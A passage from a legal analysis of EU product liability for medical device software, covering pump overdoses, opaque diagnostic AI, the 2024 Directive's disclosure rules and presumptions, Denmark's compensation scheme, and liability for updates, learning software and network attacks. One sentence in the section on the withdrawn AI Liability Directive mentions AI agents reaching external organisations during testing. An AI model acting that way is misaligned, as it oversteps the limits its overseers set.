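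That inference works less well for software, because every pump with the March update runs the same code. If the other pumps work normally, the manufacturer will argue that the software is sound and that something else went wrong at this bedside. The patient then needs to find out what was different about her pump, such as an older motor or an unusual setting, and the manufacturer is most likely to know.

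Danish judges can reverse the burden of proof when the other side holds all the evidence. The manufacturer then has to show that it was not careless. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that judges rarely do this, but they recommend the argument to patients who could not otherwise prove the causal link. Such arguments will matter for years because the 1985 Directive, which still governs older pumps, contains no disclosure rules or presumptions.

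### How often proof defeats a claim

According to the European Commission's 2018 report, proving the causal link is the hardest step towards compensation. Consumer organisations told the Commission that injured people have to pay for this proof in advance and know less about the product than the company does. The law firm CMS reports in *EU Product Liability Directive still an adequate tool* that 53% of the rejected claims in the Commission's evaluation failed because the claimant did not prove the defect or its link with the damage. Such rejections were particularly common in the medical and pharmaceutical sector.

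The figures come from a small and uneven collection of cases. The European Commission's contractors searched public and private databases and found 798 product liability claims from 2000 to 2016, or about 47 a year for the whole EU. The Commission thought the real number was probably higher. Of the cases the contractors could classify, 21.2% involved raw materials, 16.1% pharmaceuticals, 15.2% vehicles and 12.4% machinery.

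The report also estimates how disputes ended. Companies and claimants settled 46% by direct negotiation, courts decided 32%, mediation and similar procedures resolved 15%, and 7% ended in other ways, such as through an insurer. These percentages come from replies to a public consultation, so they reflect the experience of the people who chose to answer.

None of this shows how many injured patients went unpaid. The 53% is a share of rejected claims, so it leaves out patients who settled for less than their loss because their evidence was weak, and those who never sued. The figures also provide almost no evidence about software, because the contractors found only one court case on new digital technology, and it concerned a data storage unit in Bulgaria.

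The 2024 Directive should slowly produce better data. Member states must publish final product liability judgments from their appeal and supreme courts. The Commission must collect these judgments in a public database, and it must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030. The database will not include settlements, which may well remain the most common outcome.

### Medical AI that nobody can explain

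The best-known prediction that patients may go unpaid concerns black-box AI, meaning programs whose reasoning people cannot follow. In *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps*, Duffourc and Gerke (2023) analysed two drafts that the Commission published on 28 September 2022. One became the 2024 Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

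They predicted that patients would be extremely unlikely to win against anyone in two situations:

- **A program that advises a doctor.** Some cancers spread before anyone finds where they started. A program predicts the origin from a large number of genetic features, and the doctor chooses the treatment accordingly. The prediction is wrong, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. The doctor could not have checked the prediction because nobody can follow the program's reasoning.
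- **A program that decides alone.** A program reads X-rays and writes the final report on every image it considers normal. It passes only suspicious images to a radiologist. It classes an abnormal image as normal, so no doctor looks at it, and the patient's disease goes untreated.

In both examples, Duffourc and Gerke assume that the manufacturer designed the program reasonably, met every safety requirement, gave proper warnings and monitored the program after sale. They also assume that the hospital chose and introduced it with care. The program works as designed but is wrong about the patient. A court might then find no defect, partly because it might regard the program's reasoning as outside the manufacturer's control. It might also find no fault, because neither the manufacturer, the hospital nor the doctor was careless.

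Duffourc and Gerke found this troubling because a human pathologist or radiologist used to make the same decision, and the patient could sue that person for malpractice. They expected member states to fill the gaps with differing national laws. They also feared that if nobody could predict who would be liable, companies would not build some useful programs or hospitals would not use them.

The comparison with a human doctor is weaker than it appears, because a patient can sue a radiologist only if the mistake fell below the standard of care, and careful radiologists miss tumours too. So the patient loses protection only where the program makes a mistake that would have been negligent in a human. The two authors also based their ratings of likelihood on their own legal judgment, since there were no decided cases to count.

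The device industry was more optimistic. A month before the drafts appeared, MedTech Europe's *Liability challenges in AI medical technologies* (2022) argued that existing law was well equipped for AI. If an imaging program missed a finding, the paper said, the patient might have a claim against the manufacturer for designing the program badly, the doctor for skipping a plausibility check, or the hospital for failing to train its staff. But each of these claims requires a defect or a breach of duty, and Duffourc and Gerke's examples contain neither.

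### What the 2024 Directive does about proof

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 of the final directive help her do so. Suppose the faulty pump reached the market in January 2027 and the manufacturer denies everything.

The patient sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her medical records, the nurse's statement and the syringe should be enough. Under Article 9, the court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its existing records, such as a table of every complaint about flow rates since the update. The court can also require it to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

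If the documents contain trade secrets, the court can limit who sees them or allow the manufacturer to black out parts. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the patient, such as medical records that might show another cause of her injury.

The law firm Taylor Wessing writes in *Product Liability Directive* that many member states have had very limited disclosure rules until now, so the disclosure duty in Article 9 is a large change. But it covers only evidence that the defendant has, and only once a lawsuit has begun. If the patient sues only the manufacturer, national law determines whether she can obtain the pump's log from the hospital. If she also sues the supplier, Article 9 covers the supplier's records too.

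If the manufacturer does not hand over the evidence it has to disclose, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. The manufacturer therefore gains little by hiding a bad test result. The patient still has to show that the defect caused her injury, because this presumption does not cover causation.

**Obvious malfunction.** Article 10(2)(c) creates the same presumption if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. The directive's recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A pump that displays 2.5 and delivers 25 would probably qualify, provided the patient can show that the nurse typed 2.5. In her case, this presumption overlaps with the earlier one for breach of safety rules.

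Once the court accepts that the pump was defective, Article 10(3) requires it to presume that the defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind. Respiratory arrest is a typical result of a morphine overdose. The manufacturer would then have to show that something else stopped the patient's breathing.

Article 10(4) applies when, despite disclosure, proof is still excessively difficult for the patient, particularly because the case is technically or scientifically complex. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely, and the court must presume it. Recital 48 mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity. The patient must argue that the difficulty exists, but she does not have to prove it or explain how the AI works.

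How much Article 10(4) helps patients depends on the standard of proof a country's courts normally require. Where courts demand a high degree of probability, having to show only that a defect or causal link is "likely" makes a claim easier to prove. However, the directive does not define "likely", and if it means "more likely than not", the article may change little where judges already accept that standard. Mikkelsen, Petri and Bak (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that, under the Danish bill, courts "may" find a defect or causal link without full proof in complex cases. The directive requires courts to make the presumption once the patient meets the conditions.

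Under Article 10(5), the manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

### Testing the rules on a missed tumour

These rules should work well for the pump, because everyone agrees on what it was supposed to do. They are harder to apply to a diagnostic program, such as the tumour-finding program from the section on defects, whose manufacturer has documented that it finds 94% of tumours. Suppose a hospital uses the program in 2027 and it misses a patient's tumour. Doctors discover the cancer nine months later, when it has spread.

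The patient asks for disclosure, and the manufacturer hands over its test results, which confirm that the program detects 94% of tumours. Because the manufacturer complied, the court cannot presume a defect on the ground that it withheld evidence. The miss is hardly an obvious malfunction either, because the program misses six tumours in every hundred when it works as designed. The patient cannot rely on the presumption about the causal link until she has established a defect.

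Her only remaining option is to plead excessive difficulty, which requires her to show that a defect is likely. One missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect. A sound installation misses 6% of tumours. Suppose the court starts from a 5% chance that the hospital's installation has a fault that makes it miss 20%. After one miss, the chance of a fault rises to about 15%, which is still well short of likely.

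The patient could also rely on Article 7(2)(i), which requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to fulfil that purpose. The recitals mention a smoke alarm. A program that looks for early cancer is arguably similar, because its purpose is to let doctors treat the disease in time. But this is only one of several circumstances courts consider, and the public probably does not expect any program to find every tumour.

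Her position improves if the evidence shows that the program performed worse than its manufacturer had documented. The following table assumes that a faulty version misses all the tumours that a sound version would miss, and some others as well:

| Tumours the program actually finds | Missed per 100 | Missed because of the shortfall | Chance that the shortfall explains one particular miss |
|---|---|---|---|
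| 94% | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 88% | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

At 90%, the program is probably defective, but a version that met the specification would more likely than not have missed this tumour too. Without a presumption, the patient could therefore lose on causation. Under Article 10(3), the court should presume that the defect caused the damage, because a missed tumour is the kind of damage that such a defect causes. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption by running the same scan through a version that meets the specification. If that version finds the tumour, the result is stronger evidence for the patient than any percentage.

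Disclosure may also show that a program works less well for some patients than its average suggests. For example, it could find 96% of tumours in most patients but only 76% in those who have had earlier surgery. If one patient in ten has had surgery, the overall rate is still 94%. One of these patients could argue that the manufacturer should have improved the program or warned doctors not to rely on it for people like her.

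Even then, she must show that missing the tumour caused her harm. If the cancer had already spread before the scan, an earlier diagnosis might not have changed the outcome. The presumptions can help here too, but the manufacturer has a fair chance of rebutting them with medical evidence.

Duffourc and Gerke's prediction is partly out of date. The final directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply updates, even if no one understands how the program reaches its outputs. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. These passages rebut the argument that a manufacturer does not control an opaque program. They do not clearly help a patient harmed by a program that performed exactly as documented, because making a defect easier to prove does not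 help if there is no defect.

The hardest case is a program that finds more tumours than radiologists on average but misses one that any competent radiologist would have seen. The patient will argue that people are entitled to expect at least the safety of an ordinary doctor in every case. The manufacturer will reply that the average matters, because a hospital that rejected the program would miss more tumours in total. The directive does not settle which standard applies, and the answer may determine whether the gap in compensation is large or small.

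### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. According to Duffourc and Gerke, the draft would have helped people prove breaches of duties that EU or national law already imposed, but would not have created new duties of care.

The withdrawal matters most for claims against hospitals and doctors. The 2024 Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions apply only to product liability claims. If the patient with the missed tumour sues the hospital for letting untrained staff use the program, she has to rely on national rules of evidence. But Duffourc and Gerke predicted the gap even with both directives in force, so the withdrawal did not create it.

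Some members of the European Parliament want the Commission to try again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer would be held liable. The 2024 Directive already imposes such liability for medical software sold from 9 December 2026, so her comparison does not show a gap there.

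Members of the European Parliament do not divide neatly by party in this dispute. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, named Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Incidents in which AI agents reached external organisations during testing have intensified the debate. A new law written mainly for such incidents might do little for a patient whose doctor relied on a wrong prediction.

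### Industry's objection that the new rules go too far

Device companies, by contrast, worry that they will have to pay when their products were not at fault. In its February response to the Danish bill, Medicoindustrien objected that a manufacturer could spend heavily to meet strict safety rules and still face a presumption that its product was defective. Complying with those rules creates no presumption in the manufacturer's favour, even though breaking them counts against it.

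The association also considers the conditions too vague. Reasonable people can disagree about what makes a claim "plausible" or a difficulty "excessive". The association fears that courts will apply Article 10(4) to medical devices automatically, because almost every advanced device is complex. It also reports that Sweden's draft law treats the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof, although the EU describes them only as easing it.

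These objections have some force, because once a court presumes a defect, the burden of proof on that point in effect shifts to the manufacturer. But complexity alone does not trigger Article 10(4). The patient must also show that a defect or causal link is likely, which can be a serious obstacle, as in the example of the missed tumour.

Medicoindustrien complains that the presumption against a company that fails to disclose evidence applies even if the company has a legitimate reason. Article 9 already allows for several such reasons, since it requires a defendant to disclose only relevant evidence that it has, and only what is necessary and proportionate. A company should not suffer for failing to produce a document it never had, though it may have to convince a judge that it did not have it.

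Medicoindustrien's other concern is that professional investors, who now finance lawsuits in return for a share of the compensation, will support large numbers of weak claims. A small company might settle a weak claim because it cannot afford to defend itself in court, even if it would win. This could happen, particularly in collective lawsuits, but the old figures show an average of only 47 recorded claims a year across the EU, which is very low even if the true number was several times higher.

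Medicoindustrien wants the Commission to publish guidance and Danish courts to apply the presumptions with restraint. It also argues that Danish patients already have a free alternative to court and that the new law should not undermine it. Lif, the pharmaceutical industry's association, similarly asked the government in its *Høringssvar til forslag til lov om produktansvar* (2026) to preserve a Danish system that Lif considers effective.

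### Denmark's compensation without a lawsuit

The alternative is Patient Compensation (Patienterstatningen), the public scheme that Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja recommend to patients. An injured patient applies online. The scheme collects the evidence, including hospital records, and has a duty to reach the correct decision, so the patient does not carry the full burden of proof. She can add her own evidence and appeal the decision. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect the payment to be comparable to what she would win in court, without court fees.

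The scheme covers injuries caused by errors or failures in technical equipment used for examination or treatment. The Danish health minister explained in an answer to the Danish parliament that it covers every kind of equipment failure, whatever the cause. The patient does not have to show a defect as product liability law defines it, and the manufacturer need not have recalled the device.

For the patient who used the pump, this removes most of the difficulties described so far. She has to show that the pump probably failed and that the failure probably injured her. Nobody has to find the decimal routine, decide whether an update is a product or establish when the pump reached the market.

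The patient still has to show a causal link. In U.2011.1019H, the Danish Supreme Court rejected a claim that treatment with a bladder catheter had caused a woman's death. The court found this unlikely because she already had so many illnesses.

The missed tumour is a harder case, because a program that finds 94% of tumours has not obviously failed when it misses one. But the scheme also pays if the most experienced specialist in the field would have acted differently and so avoided the injury, according to its leaflet *Har du fået det værre af behandling eller medicin*. If such a specialist would have seen the tumour on the scan, the patient has a good argument for compensation, even though no one was careless and the program had no defect. The Danish scheme may therefore already fill part of the gap that Duffourc and Gerke described.

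The scheme accepts a modest number of equipment cases. Nørby and Krems (2019), replying to parliament for the health ministry, reported 494 over ten years, 173 of them in the most recent five. Metal-on-metal hip implants accounted for 194 of the 242 cases accepted in 2012 and 2013, so one type of product can dominate the figures. The reply does not separate software from other equipment or give the number of rejected applications.

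One of the accepted cases concerned a PIP breast implant. The Danish scheme can pay even though the manufacturer became insolvent, whereas in Germany the insolvency left Elisabeth Schmitt to sue the notified body.

The scheme's time limits differ from those in product liability law. According to another ministerial answer to Folketinget, patients must apply within three years of learning of the injury and no later than ten years after the event that caused it. The age of the device does not matter. If the pump from 2023 injures a Danish patient in 2034, her product liability claim has already expired, but she can apply to the scheme. The ten-year limit can, however, exclude injuries that are slow to appear. If faulty radiotherapy software overdoses a patient in 2031 and the cancer appears in 2048, she is too late for the scheme, although the 2024 Directive may still allow her to sue.

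The scheme's main drawback is that the Danish regions, which run the public hospitals, bear the liability. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that the procedure costs the manufacturer nothing. They could not confirm whether manufacturers help to finance the scheme, so "nothing" may be too strong. They also note that private hospitals' insurers may recover money from a manufacturer after paying a patient.

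The 2024 Directive does not prevent such a scheme. Medicoindustrien relies on recital 10, which concerns special liability systems for medicines. Recital 11 fits better, because under it the directive does not affect compensation schemes that operate outside liability law. Article 8(5) also allows member states to use schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims who cannot recover compensation from anyone under the directive.

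If a region compensates the pump patient and never recovers the money, taxpayers bear the cost of the manufacturer's faulty software. The manufacturer still has to answer to the competent authority, but it loses a financial reason to test its next update more carefully. If Danish law transfers the patient's rights to the region, the region might be able to sue the manufacturer in her place, as a health insurer can. It would then have to prove the defect, which the patient did not have to do, but it would have more money and better access to the pump than she had.

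## When the manufacturer's control ends: updates, learning software and cyberattacks

The rival views differ most over who is responsible for defects that arise after the sale. On a strict reading of the 1985 Directive, the manufacturer is liable only for defects the pump already had when it was supplied in 2023. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja call the manufacturer a controller as well as a creator, so they see it as responsible for as long as the pump is in use. Those who favour shared responsibility can reply that the hospital runs the network and decides when to install an update. In the 2024 Directive, EU lawmakers largely adopted the view of the manufacturer as controller, but they left open when its control ends.

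### What counts as control

Article 4(5) of the European Union's directive defines the "manufacturer's control" in two parts. The first is that the manufacturer adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or allows someone else to do so. The second is that the manufacturer can supply software updates, directly or through another company. The article does not join the two parts with "and" or "or", but according to recital 19 the ability to supply updates is enough. A manufacturer that has not updated or modified a pump for four years therefore still controls the pump if it can supply updates.

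A court judges the pump's safety as of a particular date, which can depend on when the manufacturer's control ends. Under the 1985 Directive, that date is when the manufacturer put the pump into circulation. Under Article 7(2)(e) of the new directive, it is when the pump left the manufacturer's control, if that was later. If a hospital buys a pump in January 2027 and it injures a patient in March 2031, while the manufacturer can still update it, the pump has not yet left the manufacturer's control, so the court will presumably ask how safe people could expect a pump to be in March 2031.

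Control also removes a defence. A manufacturer normally escapes liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under Article 11(2), it cannot use this defence if the defect is due to one of the following and the cause is within its control:

- software, including updates
- a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe
- a related service
- a substantial modification.

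A related service is a digital service without which the product cannot perform one of its functions. One example would be an online list of maximum doses that the manufacturer maintains and the pump uses to block dangerous settings. If a maximum on the list is wrong, the manufacturer cannot argue in its defence that the pump worked properly when it was sold. The hospital's internet connection is not a related service, but the European Union notes that a product could itself be defective if it becomes unsafe when its connection fails.

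Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja had reached a similar result for security faults under the old law. They argued that the expected use of a surgical robot includes maintaining its software, so the manufacturer cannot excuse itself by saying that a weakness was unforeseeable at the time of sale. They made an exception for attacks that are impossible to defend against, such as future ones using quantum computers. Their argument relied partly on the service agreements that usually accompany such robots, whereas control under the 2024 Directive does not depend on a contract.

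### Five versions of the pump case

Suppose a pump gives a patient a dangerous dose of morphine for one of five reasons. If she claims against the manufacturer under product liability law, the likely results are:

| Cause | Pump sold in 2023 | Pump sold in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Uncertain, because the defect may have arisen after the sale | Liable |
| Known flaw left unpatched | Liable if the flaw existed at the sale and was discoverable then | Liable |
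| Update the hospital did not install | Liable on the same conditions | Liable if the flaw existed at the sale, probably not if it arose later |
| Software that changed by learning | Uncertain, unless the original design was unsafe | Probably liable |
| Attack through the hospital's network | Liable if the pump's security was already inadequate in 2023 | Liable if the pump lacked the security people could expect |

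### A faulty update

This is the easiest case for the 2027 pump. The manufacturer supplied the update, and it doesn't matter that the hospital's technicians installed it. The result would be the same if another company had supplied it with the manufacturer's consent. The European Union gives the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer and the app's manufacturer are both liable. The same would apply to a pump sold as including another company's dose calculator.

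Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect that a manufacturer would also weaken its case in a fault-based claim by blaming its own update, because a professional should be able to handle updates to the software in its own equipment.

The 2024 Directive may help patients with older pumps. Suppose the manufacturer sends a faulty update to the 2023 pump in March 2027. Because the directive treats software as a product, the patient could argue that it covers the update as a product placed on the market in 2027. The manufacturer would answer that the update is only a component of the pump, which remains under the old law.

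Her argument is stronger if the update substantially modifies the pump, because the pump then counts as newly supplied under the directive. A small correction to the code would hardly count as a substantial modification, but an update that let the pump set doses by itself might. The Court of Justice could settle both points by interpreting Articles 2(1) and 21, which determine which of the two directives applies to a product. This could affect many patients because hospitals will keep updating old pumps for years.

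### A known flaw left unpatched

Suppose researchers publish an article in May 2029 showing that the 2027 pump misreads the rate if a nurse corrects an entry very quickly. The manufacturer does nothing, and in September a patient receives an overdose.

This flaw was in the pump from the start, so the manufacturer could not argue that it arose later. It could argue only that nobody could have discovered the flaw, and that defence fails from May at the latest, even if the manufacturer had not read the article.

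The rule on missing updates matters more for pumps that were safe when sold and became unsafe later. An encryption method that was sound in 2027 may be easy to break in 2031, so a pump whose code has not changed may no longer be safe without an update. According to recital 51, the manufacturer should be liable if it fails to supply the security updates needed to deal with such risks. The European Union's justification is that manufacturers are already responsible for safety throughout a product's life, for example under the MDR.

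This is the directive's strongest support for Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's idea of the manufacturer as controller. A breach of the duties to monitor and correct a device does not trigger the presumption of defect. But a manufacturer that neglects those duties and never issues a necessary update loses a defence that could have defeated the patient's claim.

Recital 51 also states that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. A patient therefore cannot use the directive to force the manufacturer to correct the pump, although she can claim compensation if the missing update injures her. An order to correct the pump would have to come from the competent authority under the MDR.

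The directive does not give manufacturers a grace period. If researchers publish a flaw on Monday and it injures a patient on Wednesday, no manufacturer could have written, tested and released an update in between. The manufacturer would argue that nobody can expect an update that quickly. But the patient has the better argument if the flaw was in the pump when it was sold, because strict liability does not normally depend on what the manufacturer could have done.

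### An update the hospital did not install

Suppose the manufacturer releases a correction on 1 June 2029 and tells every hospital why it is needed. One hospital postpones installing it until its monthly maintenance, and on 10 June the old version overdoses a patient.

According to recital 51, the manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if installation was beyond its control, for example because the owner did not install the update. That would protect the manufacturer if the pump had been safe when sold and had become unsafe only later, because it could then use the defence that the defect arose after the sale.

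But if the flaw already existed in January 2027, the manufacturer cannot use that defence. The hospital's delay counts as a third party's omission, so the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount.

The manufacturer may also have to explain why installation was beyond its control. If it can update the pump remotely without anyone's approval, it will struggle to blame the hospital. It makes sense to let hospitals choose when to install an update, because the pump could otherwise restart in the middle of an infusion. But hospitals need to know how urgent the update is, and their technicians have no reason to hurry if it is described as containing "minor improvements".

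A hospital that installs an update at once may spread a new fault across the ward, as in the March 2026 case, but testing the update first leaves patients on pumps with a known flaw until the tests are finished. Where national law makes a hospital liable only if it was careless, a court would probably consider how serious the manufacturer's warning was and whether staff could have used other pumps in the meantime.

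By contrast, a diabetic who carelessly ignores a safety update for her own insulin pump may lose some or all of her compensation.

### Software that changes by learning

Suppose the 2027 pump adjusts the morphine rate by itself and keeps learning from the patients it treats. After a year on a ward of mostly young accident victims, it gives a frail woman of 80 far too much morphine, although nobody has installed an update or changed a setting.

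Under Recital 50, a manufacturer remains liable for software, including machine-learning algorithms, while it has control. This applies even if the manufacturer argues that it sold safe software, which became dangerous because of the patients on this ward. The patient can also argue that the pump was defective from the start because nothing limited how far its behaviour could change. Article 7(2)(c) requires the court to consider the effect of a product's ability to learn, and the European Union explains that people can legitimately expect a design that prevents hazardous behaviour. The patient's argument would work even if the manufacturer could no longer update the pump.

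A defect is harder to prove in a pump that keeps learning. Recital 30 follows Boston Scientific in allowing a court to find a device defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That approach suits pumps with identical code, but pumps that learn on different wards gradually diverge. The pump may also keep learning after the accident, so an expert who tests it a month later may be testing different software. The hospital should therefore take the pump out of use and preserve its software.

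Learning also makes it hard to date a modification. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year limit on claims, but the pump may have changed in thousands of small steps, and a court would have to choose which one restarted the limit. If the hospital retrains the software outside the manufacturer's control, the hospital may become liable as a manufacturer, as in the earlier lung nodule example.

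### An attack through the hospital's network

In the last version, an intruder enters the hospital's network and changes the rate on a pump. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja would first ask where the failure occurred. They list six kinds of failure that attackers can cause or exploit in a surgical robot. They place five inside the robot, such as changes to its software or to the images the surgeon sees. In the sixth, the attacker takes over the robot through its communication channel. They argue that nobody can expect a manufacturer to control that channel fully, so whoever runs the network, such as the hospital, must deal with the risk.

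Under the 2024 Directive, liability depends mainly on whether the pump was defective, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding this. If it was, an attacker's part in causing the injury does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Recital 55 gives the exploitation of a vulnerability as an example. A pump that executes any network command without checking who sent it is probably defective, even if the attacker got in through the hospital's poor security.

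The two approaches give similar results when the pump's security is adequate. Suppose the intruder used a stolen staff login and the pump carried out a command that looked properly authorised. The manufacturer could argue that the pump was as safe as anyone could expect and that the patient should claim against the hospital. The patient could reply that a pump should prevent or signal a dangerous dose whoever orders it, as Annex I of the MDR requires.

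Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's distinction also suits their robot better than a pump. A pump can go on delivering a set dose without the network that a surgeon needs to operate the robot, so a court may expect the pump to be better protected against network attacks. Even for robots, the distinction is not always clear, because Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also describe indirect attacks, in which an intruder interferes with another device in the room without entering the robot's own systems.

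They also think that, under Danish law, an attack by a hostile state or a terrorist group could count as *force majeure*, an extraordinary event that frees the manufacturer from liability, unless the attack was simple and easy to prevent. Article 11 of the 2024 Directive does not list *force majeure* as a defence, so a manufacturer would instead have to argue that its pump was not defective, because the public cannot expect a pump to withstand an attack by a state. If criminals carried out the attack, the patient may at least benefit from evidence that the police collect.

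The security rules for medical devices may become clearer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products generally, exempts medical devices, but the European Commission's proposed reform of the MDR would expressly mention cybersecurity in the safety requirements of Annex I. Courts would then have less need for the non-binding guidance that worried Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, and patients could more easily rely on the presumption of defect when a device breaches a security requirement.

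### When changed software needs a new assessment

Under Annex IX of the MDR, a manufacturer must inform its notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. If the notified body has approved a device's technical file, the manufacturer also needs its approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

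This procedure is designed for planned changes that can wait for an answer. An urgent security update leaves little time for that, and software that learns continuously may change without anyone planning each change. Such software is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that a device give repeatable results, because the same patient could receive a different dose in June than in January. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by locking the software at the time of sale, collecting data from use and releasing each improved version as an ordinary update.

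The European Commission wants notified bodies to distinguish between three kinds of change:

- changes that the manufacturer can make without notifying the notified body first
- changes that it can make without prior approval
- changes that need approval.

Where appropriate, the manufacturer and the notified body would also agree on a "predetermined change control plan". For the learning pump, the plan could allow the software to change its dosing within a fixed range if each new version first passed the same tests. A change outside the range would need separate approval. The legislators have not yet adopted any of this.

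Approval in advance would save time, but the notified body would have to judge changes that do not yet exist. Many small changes can also add up to a large one. At present, a certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body must reassess the device before renewing it. The Commission would replace this limit with periodic reviews in proportion to the device's risk, which could miss gradual changes if they were not thorough enough.

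An approved plan would not protect the manufacturer from a patient's claim, because the software would still be within its control. But the plan might affect the ten-year time limit. Where safety law sets no threshold for a substantial change, the 2024 Directive treats a change as substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A change described in the plan would normally have been foreseen, so it would not restart the ten years.

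### How long control lasts

It is unclear how long a manufacturer must keep supplying safety updates. The MDR requires it to manage risks throughout the device's life but does not set a number of years. Under Recital 30, what people can expect of a product depends partly on its expected lifespan. A manufacturer that told hospitals its pump would last twelve years would therefore find it hard to justify stopping updates after six. The Medical Device Coordination Group could clarify the regulatory duty with guidance on support periods. For compensation claims, the Court of Justice would have to decide when an update is "necessary to maintain safety" under Article 11(2)(c).

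The ten-year limit on claims can also end a patient's right to compensation while the manufacturer still controls the software. For a pump sold in January 2027, that right normally ends in January 2037, even if the manufacturer still supplies updates, because ordinary updates do not extend the period (recital 58). A patient injured by a faulty update in 2038 would have to argue that the update was a separate product with its own ten-year period, or rely on fault-based liability.

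The effect of ending support is even less certain. Suppose the manufacturer announces that it will stop updating the pump on 31 December 2032. Control depends on the ability to supply updates, and a company that still has the code and the engineers has that ability even if it stops using it. On this reading, the manufacturer would remain liable for failing to supply safety updates in 2033. Its contract with the hospital could not exclude this liability, because Article 15 prevents contracts from limiting the manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

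The manufacturer could reply that, on this reading, its control would almost never end, although Article 7(2)(e) assumes that it can. It could also rely on its announcement, because a product's presentation affects what people can expect of it. This argument would be stronger if the manufacturer had told hospitals well in advance to stop using the pump after 2032. But a warning cannot make a defective product safe, and the patient may never have heard about the warning. A ruling from the Court of Justice on the word "ability" in Article 4(5)(b) would settle most of this dispute.

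The same ruling could show what else counts as losing control. The clearest case is a device whose code nobody can change after it leaves the factory. A pump that is never connected to a network is different, because a technician can still update it from a memory stick. If the manufacturer has sold the product line and handed over the code, it may no longer be able to supply updates, unless it can do so through the buyer. A court would probably be less sympathetic to a manufacturer that destroyed its means of updating the pump to escape liability.

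The directive does not state who has to prove control. A manufacturer that argues the defect arose later must prove it, so a court could also require the manufacturer to prove that the software was outside its control. That would be sensible, since the patient cannot know who still has the code. The Court of Justice may take years to answer these questions. In Boston Scientific, its judgment came nearly ten years after the company warned doctors in 2005.
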